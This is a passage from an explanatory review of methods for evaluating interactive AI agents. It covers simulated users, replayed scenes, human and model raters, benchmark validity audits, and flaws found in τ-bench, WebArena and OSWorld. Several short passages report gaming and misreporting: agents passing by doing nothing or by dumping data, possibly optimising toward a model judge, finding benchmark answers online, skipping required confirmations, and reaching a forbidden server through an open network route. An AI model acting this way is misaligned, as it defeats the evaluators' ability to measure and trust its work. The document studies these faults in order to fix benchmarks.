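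Seshadri and colleagues report an error of 15.1 points for their American participants, with 11.7 for speakers of Standard American English and 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English. Even a perfect simulator would show some error, because small samples vary by chance. Zhou, Sun and colleagues found an error of about eight points when they compared groups of people with one another in their own study.

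### Do simulators underestimate success on hard tasks?

Seshadri and colleagues also conclude that simulated users make agents look worse than they are on the hardest tasks. In the hardest bin, the agent never succeeded with simulated users but succeeded in 30.8% of episodes with Americans. However, they sorted tasks into bins by running each one five times with GPT-4o as both agent and user and counting the successes. The hardest bin contains the tasks with no successes, so its simulated success rate is 0% by definition, and the rate with people could only be the same or higher.

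A result like this can arise even if simulated users and people are exactly alike. If the agent has a 30% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, whoever plays the user, it will fail all five simulated runs on about 17 of them, since 0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17. Those 17 tasks go into the 0% bin, but when people play them, the agent succeeds about 30% of the time. The simulator therefore appears to underestimate the success rate by 30 points, although running it again on the same 17 tasks would also give about 30%.

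Some of the real tasks may still be easier with a person. To find out, the researchers would have to keep the same bins and measure simulated success again in new runs. They could also define difficulty without a simulator, for instance by how many changes the agent must make to the database. Zhou, Sun and colleagues reduced the problem by averaging success across all their simulators, so no single one determined the bins.

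The opposite finding, that simulators overestimate success on moderately difficult tasks, is more convincing. In the 60% bin, the agent succeeded in only 39.0% of episodes with people. If anything, new simulated runs would probably have had a success rate above 60%, because GPT-4o's average over all the shop tasks was 67.8%. But each bin contained only three tasks, so one odd task could account for much of the gap.

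### Attempts to make simulators more realistic

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to make GPT-5-mini act more like a human user on 50 tasks by prompting it to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. Polite turns fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human 11%. However, uncertain turns rose from 7% to 13%, further from the human 6%, and signs of emotion became rarer. The User-Sim Index fell from 70.9 to 64.6, and the calibration error rose from 18 to 29 points.

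Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with a simpler instruction to use polite expressions sparingly. The calibration error fell by 4.9 points for speakers of African American Vernacular English and rose by 2.4 points for speakers of Standard American English. These changes are hard to interpret because the researchers sorted the tasks into bins again after the new runs, and 11 of the 18 tasks moved to a different bin. Giving the simulated user an Indian name and home city reduced the error for Indian participants by 7.9 points, but giving it a Kenyan name and home city increased the error for Kenyan participants by 8.6 points.

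Another approach is to train a model on what users write. Researchers trained UserLM on 384,000 real conversations with the roles reversed, so that it learned the person's side (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap*). In the τ-bench study, UserLM-8B scored only 62.0 on the index and sometimes introduced itself as a customer service agent. The other three specially trained models did no better than many ordinary ones. One of them, HumanLike-7B, is a version of Qwen2.5-7B trained to sound more human, but it scored 59.8, compared with 69.5 for the ordinary Qwen2.5-7B. Agents succeeded less often with each of the four models than with people, probably because the models were bad at following complicated instructions.

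Newer training methods may simulate users better, but researchers often measure the improvement with another language model. In *Learning User Representations to Improve Simulation Fidelity* (2026), the judging model's scores matched human labels of which of two simulations was more faithful in 80.5% of pairs when the scores differed by one point, and in 97.4% when they differed by at least three. The check excluded pairs with equal scores. *Profile-Driven User Simulation via Reinforcement Learning with Hierarchical Rewards for Task-Oriented Dialogues* (2026) evaluates its simulator partly with the scoring rules used as rewards in training. A high score on those rules shows that the training worked as intended, but not that the simulator resembles people in other ways.

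Giving the simulated user tools, as τ²-bench does, helps with some mistakes. But Jain and Sandhu found that simulators broke at least one of their instructions in 22% to 75% of the phone company episodes, depending on the model. Barres and colleagues had found errors in only 16%, using a different simulator and a different way of counting. In many of the breaches, the simulator volunteered information, which tools can't prevent. In another, a simulated customer said she was turning off airplane mode but never did.

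### A procedure for using simulated users

Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend using simulators to compare agents broadly, then having people play the user in a smaller set of tasks. This advice and the problems above suggest the following steps.

1. Decide whether the claim is about which agent is better or how often an agent succeeds, and with which users. The best simulator may differ. When Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six, the one that ranked agents most accurately wasn't the most faithful to individual users.
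2. Run all the tasks with at least three simulators from different developers and report each result separately. Price is a poor guide to quality. In Jain and Sandhu's test, Gemma-31B kept to all its instructions in 84.5% of episodes at about two cents each, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 77.8% at 18 cents.
3. Read some of the passed and failed conversations to see whether the user followed its instructions. If the agents' order depends on the simulator, don't claim that one agent is better without human evidence.
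4. Choose a subset that covers every domain, easy and hard tasks, and requests that the policy forbids. Take the difficulty from separate runs or from the number of actions required.
5. Recruit people from the groups that will use the agent and assign them to the agents at random. Record both the automatic verdict and the participant's own.
6. Check whether people produce the same ranking, and report the gap between people and simulators for each kind of task and each group of users.

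The tester can also use the human subset to correct the overall estimate. Suppose an agent passes 76% of all tasks with simulated users. On the subset, it passes 74% with simulated users and 62% with people. Subtracting the 12-point gap from 76% gives an estimated pass rate of 64% with people on the full set. This assumes that the subset is typical of the full set. If hard tasks make up a larger share of the subset than of the full set, the tester should calculate the gap separately for easy and hard tasks and weight each gap by that group's share of the full set.

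A tester who only wants to find faults needs less human evidence. *Agent-Testing Agent* (Komoravolu and Mrini, 2025) describes a program that simulates difficult customers and makes the next one harder whenever the agent succeeds. The program took 20 to 30 minutes to test an agent, while ten human testers took days. If a simulated customer gets an agent to book the wrong flight, the developer can confirm the error from the transcript, however unusual the customer was. But the number of faults found this way doesn't show how often real customers would encounter them.

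## Replaying recorded scenes and letting people judge what the agent does next

Recordings capture real human behaviour, which a simulated user may not reproduce, but a recorded person can't respond to what the agent does. DeepMind's Standardised Test Suite, described in *Evaluating Multimodal Interactive Agents* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022), therefore uses recordings only for the start of each scene. The agent then continues on its own, and people judge the result on video, so the agent doesn't lose points for departing from the recording.

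The agents of that time were small by current standards. The main one had 56 million parameters and learned mostly by imitating human players. Their scores are now only of historical interest, but anyone testing newer agents must still decide who or what judges success.

### From a recording to a verdict

The test takes place in the Playhouse, a simulated 3D house with furniture and objects that players can move. One player, the setter, gives instructions or asks questions, and the other, the solver, carries them out or answers. DeepMind had already recorded nearly three years' worth of play between people in these roles.

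In one scene, the setter's instruction is "touch the candle which is right of yellow candle with pillow". To test an agent, a program restores the house to its recorded state and replays what both players did until the setter has given the instruction. During this context period, the agent sees what the recorded solver saw and has to repeat the solver's actions. The agent then takes over. In one attempt, an agent picked up the pillow and touched the correct candle with it. In another, an agent picked up the yellow candle and touched a nearby cushion. It seems to have understood "touch" and "yellow candle" but not how the parts of the instruction fit together.

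A rater then watches a video of the attempt and marks the first moment of success or failure. If the agent fails before it succeeds, the attempt counts as a failure.

The suite has 16 categories, such as lifting objects, arranging them and answering yes-or-no questions. For each category, Abramson and colleagues chose ten scenes from recordings kept out of the training data, including some easy ones. Each agent plays each scene ten times, because its actions are partly random. This gives 16 × 10 × 10 = 1,600 attempts per agent, and the agent's score is the percentage that raters mark as successes.

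The alternative was live evaluation, in which a person plays the setter and judges the agent during the game. For this, DeepMind used about 2,200 five-minute episodes per agent, or roughly 183 hours of play. The suite took less than a sixth of the human time, since raters can skip through a video and don't have to think up instructions. It also gives every agent the same instructions. In live play, people tended to give weaker agents easier instructions, which made those agents look better than they were. The suite can also test agents that are too slow for live play, such as the team's largest agent.

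### How well the suite predicts live success

A cheaper test is useful only if it ranks agents in much the same order as live evaluation. Abramson and colleagues compared the suite with two automatic measures. One of these, *log probability*, measures how much probability an agent assigned to the actions that a person took in a recording. At most moments the person does nothing, so an agent can score well by predicting inaction. The measure also gives the one grasp that decides whether the task succeeds no more weight than any of the pauses.

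*Scripted tasks* use standard instructions, such as lifting a named object, and a program checks the outcome. The programmer has to decide how high an object must rise to count as lifted. Answers to open questions such as "what are you looking at right now" are hard to check with a program at all.

The researchers measured agreement with Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the agents and ignores the size of the differences between them. If no two agents tie, the formula is

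ρ = 1 − 6Σ*d*² / (*n*(*n*² − 1))

where *n* is the number of agents and *d* is the difference between an agent's two ranks. Identical orders give 1, opposite orders give −1, and unrelated orders give about 0.

| Measure | Rank correlation with live evaluation |
|---|---|
| Log probability | 0.46 |
| Scripted tasks | 0.64 |
| Standardised Test Suite | 0.81 |

The suite did best, with a correlation of 0.81, but it still may not reliably distinguish two similar agents. Suppose ten agents form five pairs, with large gaps between the pairs and a tiny gap within each pair. A test that reverses every pair but otherwise ranks the agents correctly misplaces each agent by one rank, so Σ*d*² = 10 and ρ = 1 − 60/990 ≈ 0.94. DeepMind's agents also differed widely. Their scores on the suite spanned about 70 points, and they included one without vision and one trained on a sixteenth of the data. As with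 the clembench rankings, the correlation may mostly reflect these large differences, while a developer usually wants to know whether a small change has helped.

Some of the agreement also comes from the design, because the suite's categories closely follow the prompts that people received in live evaluation. This is sensible, but a suite on other topics might agree less with live evaluation. Abramson and colleagues add that designers could raise the correlation by choosing or dropping scenes. The higher correlation would then need to be checked on new agents, because the chosen scenes may happen to suit the old ones.

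An earlier study by the same group suggests that replayed scenes can also predict the success rate itself. In *Imitating Interactive Intelligence* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2020), raters judged the best agent successful in 57.0% of replayed scenes and 59.0% of live games. The researchers left out two kinds of task that didn't suit replay, one of which involves the solver handing something to the setter.

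### A blind agent and careless people

The agent without vision did reasonably well on questions but failed nearly all instructions. Many questions have only a few possible answers, and the agent had learned from the training data which were common, but it couldn't carry out an instruction such as finding a pillow by guessing. A decent score on questions is therefore weak evidence that an agent has looked at the room, and an overall score that mixes questions with instructions hides the problem. Abramson and colleagues left it to later work to develop a scoring rule that penalises guessing.

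Testing a blind agent can also show which role depends more on vision. In the 2020 study, raters judged a blind agent successful in 2.3% of episodes as solver and 17.8% as setter. A setter can often ask a valid question, such as whether there is a train in the room, without looking.

The raters also made mistakes. The team regularly gave them episodes with known answers, and their balanced accuracy was close to 90%. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of successes and the share of failures that raters identify correctly, so someone who marks everything as a success gets 50%.

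Abramson and colleagues consider the variation from these errors small. But errors can also shrink the differences between agents. If raters recognise 90% of successes and 90% of failures, an agent with a true success rate of *p* scores 0.9*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*), or 0.1 + 0.8*p*. An agent that succeeds 80% of the time scores 74%, and one that succeeds 60% of the time scores 58%. The gap falls from 20 points to 16, and running more attempts won't restore it. Taking the majority vote of three raters would raise accuracy to about 97% if they err independently, but they may not, because an ambiguous scene can mislead all of them.

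People who attempted the scenes themselves scored only about 73% on average, though experts came close to 100%. To find out why the average was so low, the team reviewed 100 human attempts that raters had marked as failures.

| Reason for the failure verdict | Attempts |
|---|---|
| Player made no attempt | 25 |
| Player was clumsy or inattentive | 19 |
| Player ran out of time | 13 |
| Player could not control the avatar | 2 |
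| Rater applied the criteria too strictly | 15 |
| Answer or scene was ambiguous | 15 |
| Rater marked a success as a failure | 11 |

Hardly any of these failures looks like a failure to understand language. The last three rows make up 41% of them, so if the sample was typical, more generous rating could have raised the human score by up to 11 points, to about 84%. DeepMind's best agents had roughly reached the human average by then, but a quarter of the failures behind that average came from people who didn't try. An agent that matches such a score hasn't necessarily matched what people can do, so a tester should also report the scores of practised players.

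### Training on scripted tasks

A scripted task can become a worse measure once developers train agents on it. The team later tested this in *Improving Multimodal Interactive Agents with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Abramson, Ahuja and colleagues, 2022). In reinforcement learning, an agent tries actions and learns from rewards. Some agents received rewards from the programs that checked six scripted tasks: going to an object, lifting it, placing it next to another, naming its colour, counting objects and saying whether something was in the room.

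These agents did well on the six tasks. The researchers then gave them 162 new scenes, drawn at random from games in which people had tried to give an agent instructions it would struggle with. The agents did poorly on these scenes and in live play. The researchers suspect the agents couldn't cope with the variety of what people asked, which seems likely because the scripted instructions followed fixed templates.

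Another agent learned from human judgments instead. Raters placed more than five million marks on recorded games, showing where a player moved closer to the goal or further from it. A model learned to predict these marks, and its predictions served as the agent's rewards. The agent did better on the new scenes than agents that had only imitated people. It also roughly doubled the imitating agent's score on the scripted placing task, although it had never received a reward from that task's program. In live play, it succeeded 89% of the time, more than nine-tenths of the human rate.

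The earlier correlation of 0.64 therefore holds only for agents trained similarly to those in the comparison. The same caution applies to replayed scenes, because the successful agent had practised on other recordings with a replayed setter. Its live score is better evidence of progress than its score on the suite.

### When the partner stops responding

The Standardised Test Suite's main limitation is that the setter stands still and silent once the agent has taken over. The program doesn't replay the setter's later actions because they might make no sense if the agent does something different. The agent therefore can't hand the setter an object or get an answer to a question.

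This leaves out much of conversational grounding. In a recording from 2020, a setter who was looking at a red toy aeroplane asked the solver to lift "the object next to the magenta table". The solver lifted a blue keyboard beside the table, which counted as a success. A careful agent might have asked which object the setter meant, but in the suite it would get no reply and its time would run out while it waited. Some raters also marked solvers down for typing unnecessary messages. The test can therefore reward an agent for guessing when it ought to ask.

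Abramson and colleagues suggest splitting a recorded dialogue into several scenes and testing one reply in each. They concede that this isn't very realistic, because each scene puts the agent back on the path the recorded person took. An agent that caused a misunderstanding in one scene would never have to clear it up in the next. They also suggest letting a trained agent play the setter, which would give the tested agent a partner that responds to it but would introduce the problems of simulated users.

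Replay also requires a program that can restore the exact state of the world, which rules out most physical settings. Other researchers couldn't simply adopt the suite, because DeepMind didn't release the house, the recordings or the rating tools.

### How testers judge SIMA 2

Agents in 3D worlds can now build on large models that handle both images and text. Google DeepMind's announcement, *SIMA 2* (2025), presented one such agent as an "interactive gaming companion". SIMA 2 is based on the company's Gemini model, sees the same screen as a human player, and controls the game through a keyboard and mouse. In the technical report *SIMA 2*, the SIMA Team (2025) tested it mainly in commercial video games. Each test begins from a saved game that the agent hasn't trained on, so the starting point is fixed, as in the older suite, but there is no recorded partner.

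The team decides whether the agent has succeeded in three ways.

| Basis for the verdict | Where the team uses it | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| The program's own record of objects and events | Research environments and Minecraft | Commercial games rarely make this record available |
| Text and colours on the screen, and the agent's key presses | Games such as Valheim and No Man's Sky | Covers only outcomes that leave a recognisable sign |
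| Five people who each watch the video | Tasks for which a program can't easily check success | Costs more |

The team has made the scripted tasks that are checked by reading the screen stricter. The right text now has to stay on the screen for several seconds, and some tasks limit how much the agent may do after it has finished. This makes it harder for an agent to pass by opening the right menu while clicking at random. In other tests, the agent receives a series of instructions, each after it has completed the previous one, and has to complete them all.

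The team also measured people with and without the agent's time limits. Some limits were as short as three seconds, so people failed because they weren't ready or the connection was slow. SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor on games it was trained on and came close to the human average. The pattern was similar whether people or programs judged success.

The SIMA Team compared SIMA 2, in games it had never played, with people on their first attempt, because a person learns the basics within two or three tasks. These beginners succeeded in about 19% of attempts on a set of Minecraft tasks and 32% on a set from the Viking game ASKA. SIMA 2 completed at least some tasks in 26 of 50 Minecraft categories. The team warns against drawing strong conclusions from such comparisons because people more often ran out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

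All these success rates are for carrying out instructions, so, like the 2022 scores, they don't measure two-way dialogue. The SIMA Team illustrates SIMA 2's conversation only with examples. In one, a user asks what some egg-shaped objects are made of, and the agent walks over, reads the label on the screen and reports that they contain carbon. The SIMA Team says the agent can ask for clarification when a request is ambiguous, but doesn't report how often it does so or whether it makes good use of the answer.

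### Whether models can replace the raters

DeepMind had tried automatic raters from the beginning, training a model in 2020 to predict whether human raters would mark an episode as a success. Its estimates of different agents' success rates followed the human verdicts closely, with an R² of 0.923, where 1 is a perfect fit. But on individual episodes by the best agent, its balanced accuracy was only 62%.

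Both results are possible because errors in opposite directions cancel out. Suppose an agent succeeds in 50 of 100 episodes. If the model labels 19 of the successes as failures and 19 of the failures as successes, the measured success rate is still 50%, although 38 of the model's judgments are wrong. Such a model can help compare agents, but a developer couldn't rely on it to find the failed episodes.

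In *Vision-Language Models as Success Detectors*, Du, Konyushkova and colleagues (2023) trained a larger model on human verdicts from the Standardised Test Suite. On familiar tasks, its balanced accuracy was 83% to 85%, even when the agents were new, compared with about 88% for people. On new tasks, such as arranging objects in a square when the training data had only arcs and triangles, its accuracy fell to 59%. An earlier model built specially for the suite scored 50% on these tasks, no better than chance. Automatic raters could therefore do much of the rating for an existing suite, but its designers would still need people whenever they added new kinds of scene.

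During SIMA 2's training, Gemini judges video of each attempt and scores it from 0 to 100, with 50 or more counting as success. The developers adjusted the scoring instructions until the results agreed with human preferences on a small set of videos. After practising in ASKA with these scores as rewards, the agent passed 50 on every task in a fixed set and overtook the average of experienced human players.

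That result is hard to interpret because the same kind of judge provided both the rewards and the final scores, so the agent may have learned to do what Gemini scores highly. A separate test, in which people guided the agent through ASKA's early stages, is more convincing. A version that had practised with such rewards got much further than the original and built a shelter within an hour.

The need for such judges is growing as models generate the test worlds. The SIMA Team also trained and scored its agent in worlds created by Genie 3, where the tester has no list of objects. Hadsell, Rivas and Qi announced Genie 3's successor in *Genie 4* (October 2026).

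Some current models come close to human raters when judging gameplay videos. *PlaySuite* (2026) has a model assign each recording of an agent's play to one of five levels of progress. On 60 videos, Qwen3.5-9B was within one level of an individual human rating 90.4% of the time, while two people were within one level of each other 93.0% of the time. This measure is lenient, since two raters choosing levels at random would be within one level 52% of the time, but the model agreed with people almost as well as they agreed with one another. The larger Gemma-4-31B was within one level only 77.3% of the time, so a tester has to check the particular model rather than assume that a larger one will rate accurately.

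A program that inspects a game directly can still judge it more accurately than a model that watches video of it. *SWE-Game* (2026) compared the two on 1,200 statements about games written by coding agents, such as that a particular mechanic worked. Against human labels, the programs had a balanced accuracy of 92.6% and the video model 78.4%.

Models can also rank systems much as people do but get the scores wrong. *WMEval* (2026) had a model and three people rate videos from four world generators and a conventional game engine. The two rankings differed only in one pair, but the model gave one generator 0.73 out of 1 where people gave it 0.51. The bias can also go the other way, as in *OSCAR* (2026), where GPT-5 missed about a third of the real successes in videos of robots. A tester who wants to report a success rate therefore needs human verdicts on a sample of the agent's own episodes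 to measure both kinds of error.

Small improvements are the hardest to judge. *Keep or Roll Back?* (2026) examined agents that repeatedly retrain themselves, where a test determines whether each new version is kept. Decisions based on off-the-shelf models matched those based on the true success check in only 24 to 27 of 38 cases, compared with 35 for a classifier built for the purpose.

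## Checking that a pass requires the ability and a fail shows its lack

Even a perfect rater can only establish whether the agent completed the task. Whether the task requires any understanding depends on its design. In *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) define *task validity* to mean that an agent can complete the task if and only if it has the target ability. *Outcome validity* means that the verdict is positive if and only if the agent completed the task.

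WebArena, a set of tasks on copies of websites, lacks task validity in places because its copy of Reddit limits the number of requests, which can lock out an agent that is able to do the task. It also has a problem with outcome validity, since a wrong answer can pass. In one task, the agent has to work out how long it takes to walk from MIT to Harvard and then drive to Boston's airport. The reference answer is 63 minutes, but the language model acting as judge accepted one agent's answer of 45 minutes for the walk and 8 for the drive, a total of 53.

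Zhu and colleagues turned the two conditions into the Agentic Benchmark Checklist, which has 10 checks of task validity, 20 of outcome validity and 13 of how designers report their results. They applied it to ten widely used agent benchmarks and found task flaws in seven, outcome flaws in seven and reporting shortcomings in all ten. Only GAIA had published a score for a trivial agent, a search engine.

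### The agent that did nothing

τ-bench shows why such scores matter. When a simulated customer asks for something the policy forbids, the agent should look up the booking, find the rule and refuse. Doing nothing leaves the database in the same state, so unless the task also requires some particular text in the agent's messages, the program can't tell a refusal from silence.

An agent that returned an empty response passed 38% of the airline tasks (19 of 50) and 6% of the shop tasks. An agent based on GPT-4o, which talked to the customers, passed 35% of the airline tasks. Another trivial agent, which output all the data it could reach, passed 40% of the airline tasks and 9.6% of the shop tasks. It passed a few more tasks than the empty-response agent because, in those tasks, the program checks only whether the output contains a short piece of text such as "4".

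Which kind of validity failed here depends on how the task is defined. If the task is to leave the database alone, the silent agent completed it without the ability. If the task is to refuse, the agent didn't complete it and shouldn't have passed. Zhu and colleagues classify the flaw as a task problem in their introduction and as an outcome problem in their detailed assessment. A designer can fix it in much the same way in either case, by requiring the agent to tell the customer why it refused and checking that it did.

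The free passes also inflate the scores of agents that do try. Suppose an agent scores 60% on a test in which 38% of the tasks are free. If it passed all the free ones, it solved 22 of every 62 others, or about 35%. With an overall score *s* and a share *f* of free tasks, the pass rate on the rest is

(*s* − *f*)/(1 − *f*)

which has the same form as Cohen's kappa. This is a minimum. An agent that failed 8 of the 38 free tasks, by making changes it should have refused to make, would have solved 30 of the other 62, or 48%. GPT-4o must have failed some of the free tasks too, since it scored below 38%, and the formula would give it a negative pass rate. It is therefore better to report the two groups of tasks separately than to correct the total.

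Developers have since repaired much of τ-bench. In *SABER*, Cuadron, Yu and colleagues (2025), working for Amazon, reviewed every airline and shop task, corrected answer keys and filled in vague instructions. Barres and colleagues adopted fixes from Amazon and other contributors, including Anthropic, in τ³-Bench and tightened some of the criteria. EvalScope, a software package for running benchmarks, lists more than 75 fixes in that release.

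Correcting the answer key doesn't by itself stop agents from passing without the ability, because when an agent should refuse a request, the right result is still an unchanged database. In *Silent Instrument Errors Reorder Agent Leaderboards*, Liu (2026) examined the original test as run by the Holistic Agent Leaderboard (HAL), a public ranking of agents at Princeton University. In November 2026, agents still passed HAL's lookup-only tasks whenever the database stayed the same.

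### The audit in order

A tester can look for such faults before trusting any scores. The order below runs roughly from the cheapest check to the most laborious.

| Check | Warning sign | Likely fault |
|---|---|---|
| 1. An agent that does nothing | It passes some tasks | The starting state already counts as success |
| 2. An agent that guesses or outputs everything | It scores well | There are too few possible answers, or the checker ignores wrong answers next to the right one |
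| 3. An agent denied the relevant input | It does almost as well as before | The task doesn't require the ability |
| 4. A reference solver, which carries out a known solution | It fails | Nobody can complete the task, or the checker rejects correct work |
| 5. Human pilots | Capable people fail, or reach different results that all seem right | The instructions are unclear or the answer key is too narrow |
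| 6. Outliers | Every agent fails an easy task, or weak agents pass a hard one | The task is broken or has a shortcut |
| 7. Transcripts | What the agent did doesn't match the verdict | The answers leaked, the grader failed or the agent broke the rules |

Some designers now use the checklist to audit their own tests. *Automating ML for Science* (2026), which tests whether agents can improve machine-learning methods used in research, reports that pilot runs revealed several shortcuts, which its designers then removed. They say the main remaining gap is the lack of a comparison with human researchers.

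### Guessing, and games that captions can win

*Using Game Play to Investigate Multimodal and Conversational Grounding* (Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues, 2024) added image games to clembench. Its version of MatchIt has 60 pairs of images in three equal groups: identical, similar and completely different. Two players who always answer "different" are right two-thirds of the time, so they score 67. Pixtral-12B, a small open model, scored 63, slightly less than this fixed answer would, so its score is not evidence of even modest ability. Reporting scores for the identical and the different pairs separately would expose a player who always gives the same answer.

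The Game Master also tells each player to describe its image and then to ask a question, so a success is weak evidence that the agent would have thought to ask without being told to.

The third check, removing the relevant input, showed that the agent could still answer many questions about a room without vision. It also revealed a less obvious shortcut in the reference game. The designers wanted to test whether the describer would contrast the target with the other two images, for example by writing "the one without cars". Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 81 and GPT-4o scored 75, and these high scores surprised the researchers.

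The transcripts explained part of this success. The GPT-4 models in particular described the target in such detail that the partner could pick it out without being told how it differed from the other two images. Removing those images made no difference. The verdict was correct because the partner found the right image, but the game mostly tested captioning, or describing one image on its own, rather than whether the describer considers what its partner might confuse the target with.

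Captioning stopped working on boards crowded with puzzle pieces, where the three images differed only slightly. The researchers suspect that the models couldn't see the pieces properly, so this failure may not show that they couldn't contrast images. A cleaner check of that ability would keep the target the same and change the other images. For a photograph of two giraffes, "the giraffes" is enough if the other images show kitchens, but not if they show giraffes too. A describer who writes the same thing both times is probably ignoring the other images. Hakimov, Abdullayeva and colleagues also suggest rewarding short descriptions, which would make exhaustive captions a poor strategy.

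### Whether a competent agent can pass

A reference solver shows that at least one way of doing the task works. It is less useful if the known solution is also the answer key. In τ-bench, for example, a list of actions produces the expected database, so replaying those actions should pass even if they break the airline's policy.

Many of the answer keys contained errors. Zhu and colleagues had given τ-bench full marks for having verified answers and solvable tasks, citing the checks its designers described. Later that year, Cuadron and colleagues estimated that faults in the tasks had limited scores to roughly 70% in the airline domain and 92% in the retail domain. A checklist can miss many faults if the person filling it in relies on the designers' account and doesn't attempt the tasks.

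In one airline task, the answer key required a $150 certificate for a customer whose flight was delayed. The policy allows this only if the customer changes or cancels the booking, and this customer wanted to do neither, so an agent had to break the policy to pass. In another task, the policy allowed a booking with no bags or with three free ones, but the key accepted only the booking with no bags. In three others, the key listed no actions although the agent should have cancelled, changed or made a booking, so a competent agent failed and one that did nothing could pass.

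Cuadron and colleagues also found that 31 of the 50 airline instructions and 53 of the 115 shop instructions lacked necessary detail. For example, a customer asks to pay with "the credit card" but has two on file, and the answer key accepts only one. A human pilot would have helped here, because two people playing that customer might well have chosen different cards.

The repairs changed which agent looked best.

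| Agent | Original airline tasks (%) | Repaired airline tasks (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 45.3 | 78.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 51.3 | 72.1 |
| Qwen3-Thinking-235B | 49.3 | 58.5 |

GPT-5 went from last to first. The figures don't show whether the better keys or the clearer instructions caused this change, and each is an average of only three runs. However, another review also found faulty tasks. HAL's page *τ-bench (airline, original)* lists known problems in 24 of the 50 tasks, and *τ-bench (airline, clean)* keeps only the other 26.

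Ambiguity distorts a score even more if the score requires repeated success. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents*, concluded that errors and ambiguities in airline tasks had led the test to understate by nearly 50% agents' ability to pass the same task five times out of five. If an unclear instruction makes a competent agent fail one time in five, the agent passes all five attempts only 0.8⁵ ≈ 33% of the time.

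Rigid checks, such as the format rules that end episodes in clembench, can have the same effect. Kirgis and colleagues report that CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published research, accepted too narrow a range of results and so understated the score of Claude Opus 4.5 by 17%. They also report that tool errors have accounted for half or more of the failures on some benchmarks, and that adding missing tools often raised scores by over 10%. A tool error may be the agent's own fault, so the tester has to find out whether a correct request would have worked.

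Tasks can also break after release. OSWorld tests agents that operate a computer, and some of its tasks use live websites. Zhu and colleagues found that changes to these sites had broken 13 of the 46 Chrome tasks. They estimate that this lowered one agent's score by 28 points, which is right only if the agent would otherwise have passed all 13. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) attributes seven of the recorded failures (4.7%) to broken tasks, such as those leading to dead search engines or to puzzles designed to keep programs out. It advises designers to replay a sample of tasks before release and to report how often the checker rejects correct work.

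Making a checker more generous can cause it to pass attempts that should fail. *OSWorld 2.0* (2026) therefore looks for both wrongful fails and wrongful passes. It has two people independently complete each task from start to finish, and it removes any task that remains impossible or ambiguous. It also looks for ways to earn credit without doing what the user asked. For example, if the user wants the shortest walking route, a checker that looks only at the places along the way would also accept a driving route.

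### Outliers and transcripts

A task that no agent can solve may be very hard, or it may be broken. In May 2026, Terminal-Bench (2026), a test of work on the command line, released version 2.1 with changes to 28 tasks. Agents then solved several tasks that none had solved before, leaving no task unsolved. The largest gains came from fixing unclear specifications, unsuitable computing resources and tasks that had stopped working as outside software changed. The old results would have misled anyone who used them to find the limits of current agents.

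Suspiciously easy successes need checking too. Zhu and colleagues used the checklist to revise CVE-Bench, which tests whether agents can break into web applications. In trial runs, agents kept succeeding at one attack, which required making the application contact a forbidden server. They could contact the server themselves because it was on the same network. Closing this route lowered the success rates by 10%.

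Some faults are visible in the transcripts but not in the final scores. τ-bench came with an agent whose prompt contained worked examples, and these included tasks from the test itself. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (HAL, 2025) reports that an automated analysis of the transcripts found the leak. HAL's page for the test, *TAU-bench Airline*, records that the team removed this agent's results in December 2025.

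Transcripts can also show that an agent reached the right result in the wrong way, for instance by skipping a required confirmation. Cao, Driouich and Thomas found breaches of procedure in 27% to 78% of reported successes (*A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation*, 2026).

Liu used stored transcripts to explain a score gap on HAL. Nine models had each played the τ-bench airline agent in two versions, one with general-purpose software around the model and one with software written for τ-bench. The general-purpose version scored 13 points lower on tasks that involve the database. But τ-bench grades an episode only after it formally ends, for example when the simulated user sends a stop signal. In about half of its episodes, the general-purpose version sent a closing message and quit, the signal never came, and HAL stored the ungraded episode as a failure.

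When Liu graded the missing episodes, the gap disappeared. In 23 of them, the agent had correctly made a change that the task required. But most of the improvement came from lookup tasks, which an agent can pass just by leaving the database unchanged. Equal grading therefore gave the general-purpose version its share of these passes as well as credit for real successes. HAL's maintainers confirmed the error and published a warning in October 2026, but left the archived scores unchanged. Liu recommends that every leaderboard report the share of episodes it graded.

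Even the transcripts may need checking. τ-bench's grader works out the correct result by carrying out the answer key's actions in the same environment that records the agent's actions. Liu found the grader's actions listed as the agent's in 68% of HAL's 2,334 public airline records. In 58 records, the agent had used no tools, yet the list showed the complete correct sequence, so someone who read only the list would have concluded that the agent had taken every correct action.

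### Instances and games seen in training

Agents sometimes look up the answers during a test. Kirgis and colleagues cite agents that found solutions to security challenges in blogs, and others that opened the benchmark's dataset online. The transcript shows such searches, but not what an agent saw in training. A describer that plays Taboo well may have seen the same target word before, or practised thousands of rounds with other words.

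Testing an agent on new instances of a game can help detect memorised answers, but only a new game can show whether the skill extends beyond the familiar one. Suppose an agent scores 90 on the published Taboo words, 88 on new words of similar frequency and 60 on an unfamiliar game that also involves describing things. It probably hasn't memorised the words, but much of its skill may be specific to Taboo. Similarly, after training, Li's small model completed more episodes of familiar games but no more episodes of unfamiliar ones.

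Practising a game is legitimate, but it limits what a high score can show. The drop from 88 to 60 could also mean that the new game is harder. To find out, the tester needs scores on both games from people or from an agent that has practised neither.

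## Measuring the uncertainty of a score and finding which abilities it reflects

Chance alone is unlikely to produce a drop from 88 to 60 unless the tester ran very few episodes, but many published differences between agents are much smaller. In clembench's 2023 reference game, Claude v1.3 scored 82.5 and GPT-4 scored 75.0. Each model played the same 40 instances with a copy of itself, so the Claude pair found the right grid 33 times and the GPT-4 pair 30 times, a difference of only three grids.

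### How far chance can move a score

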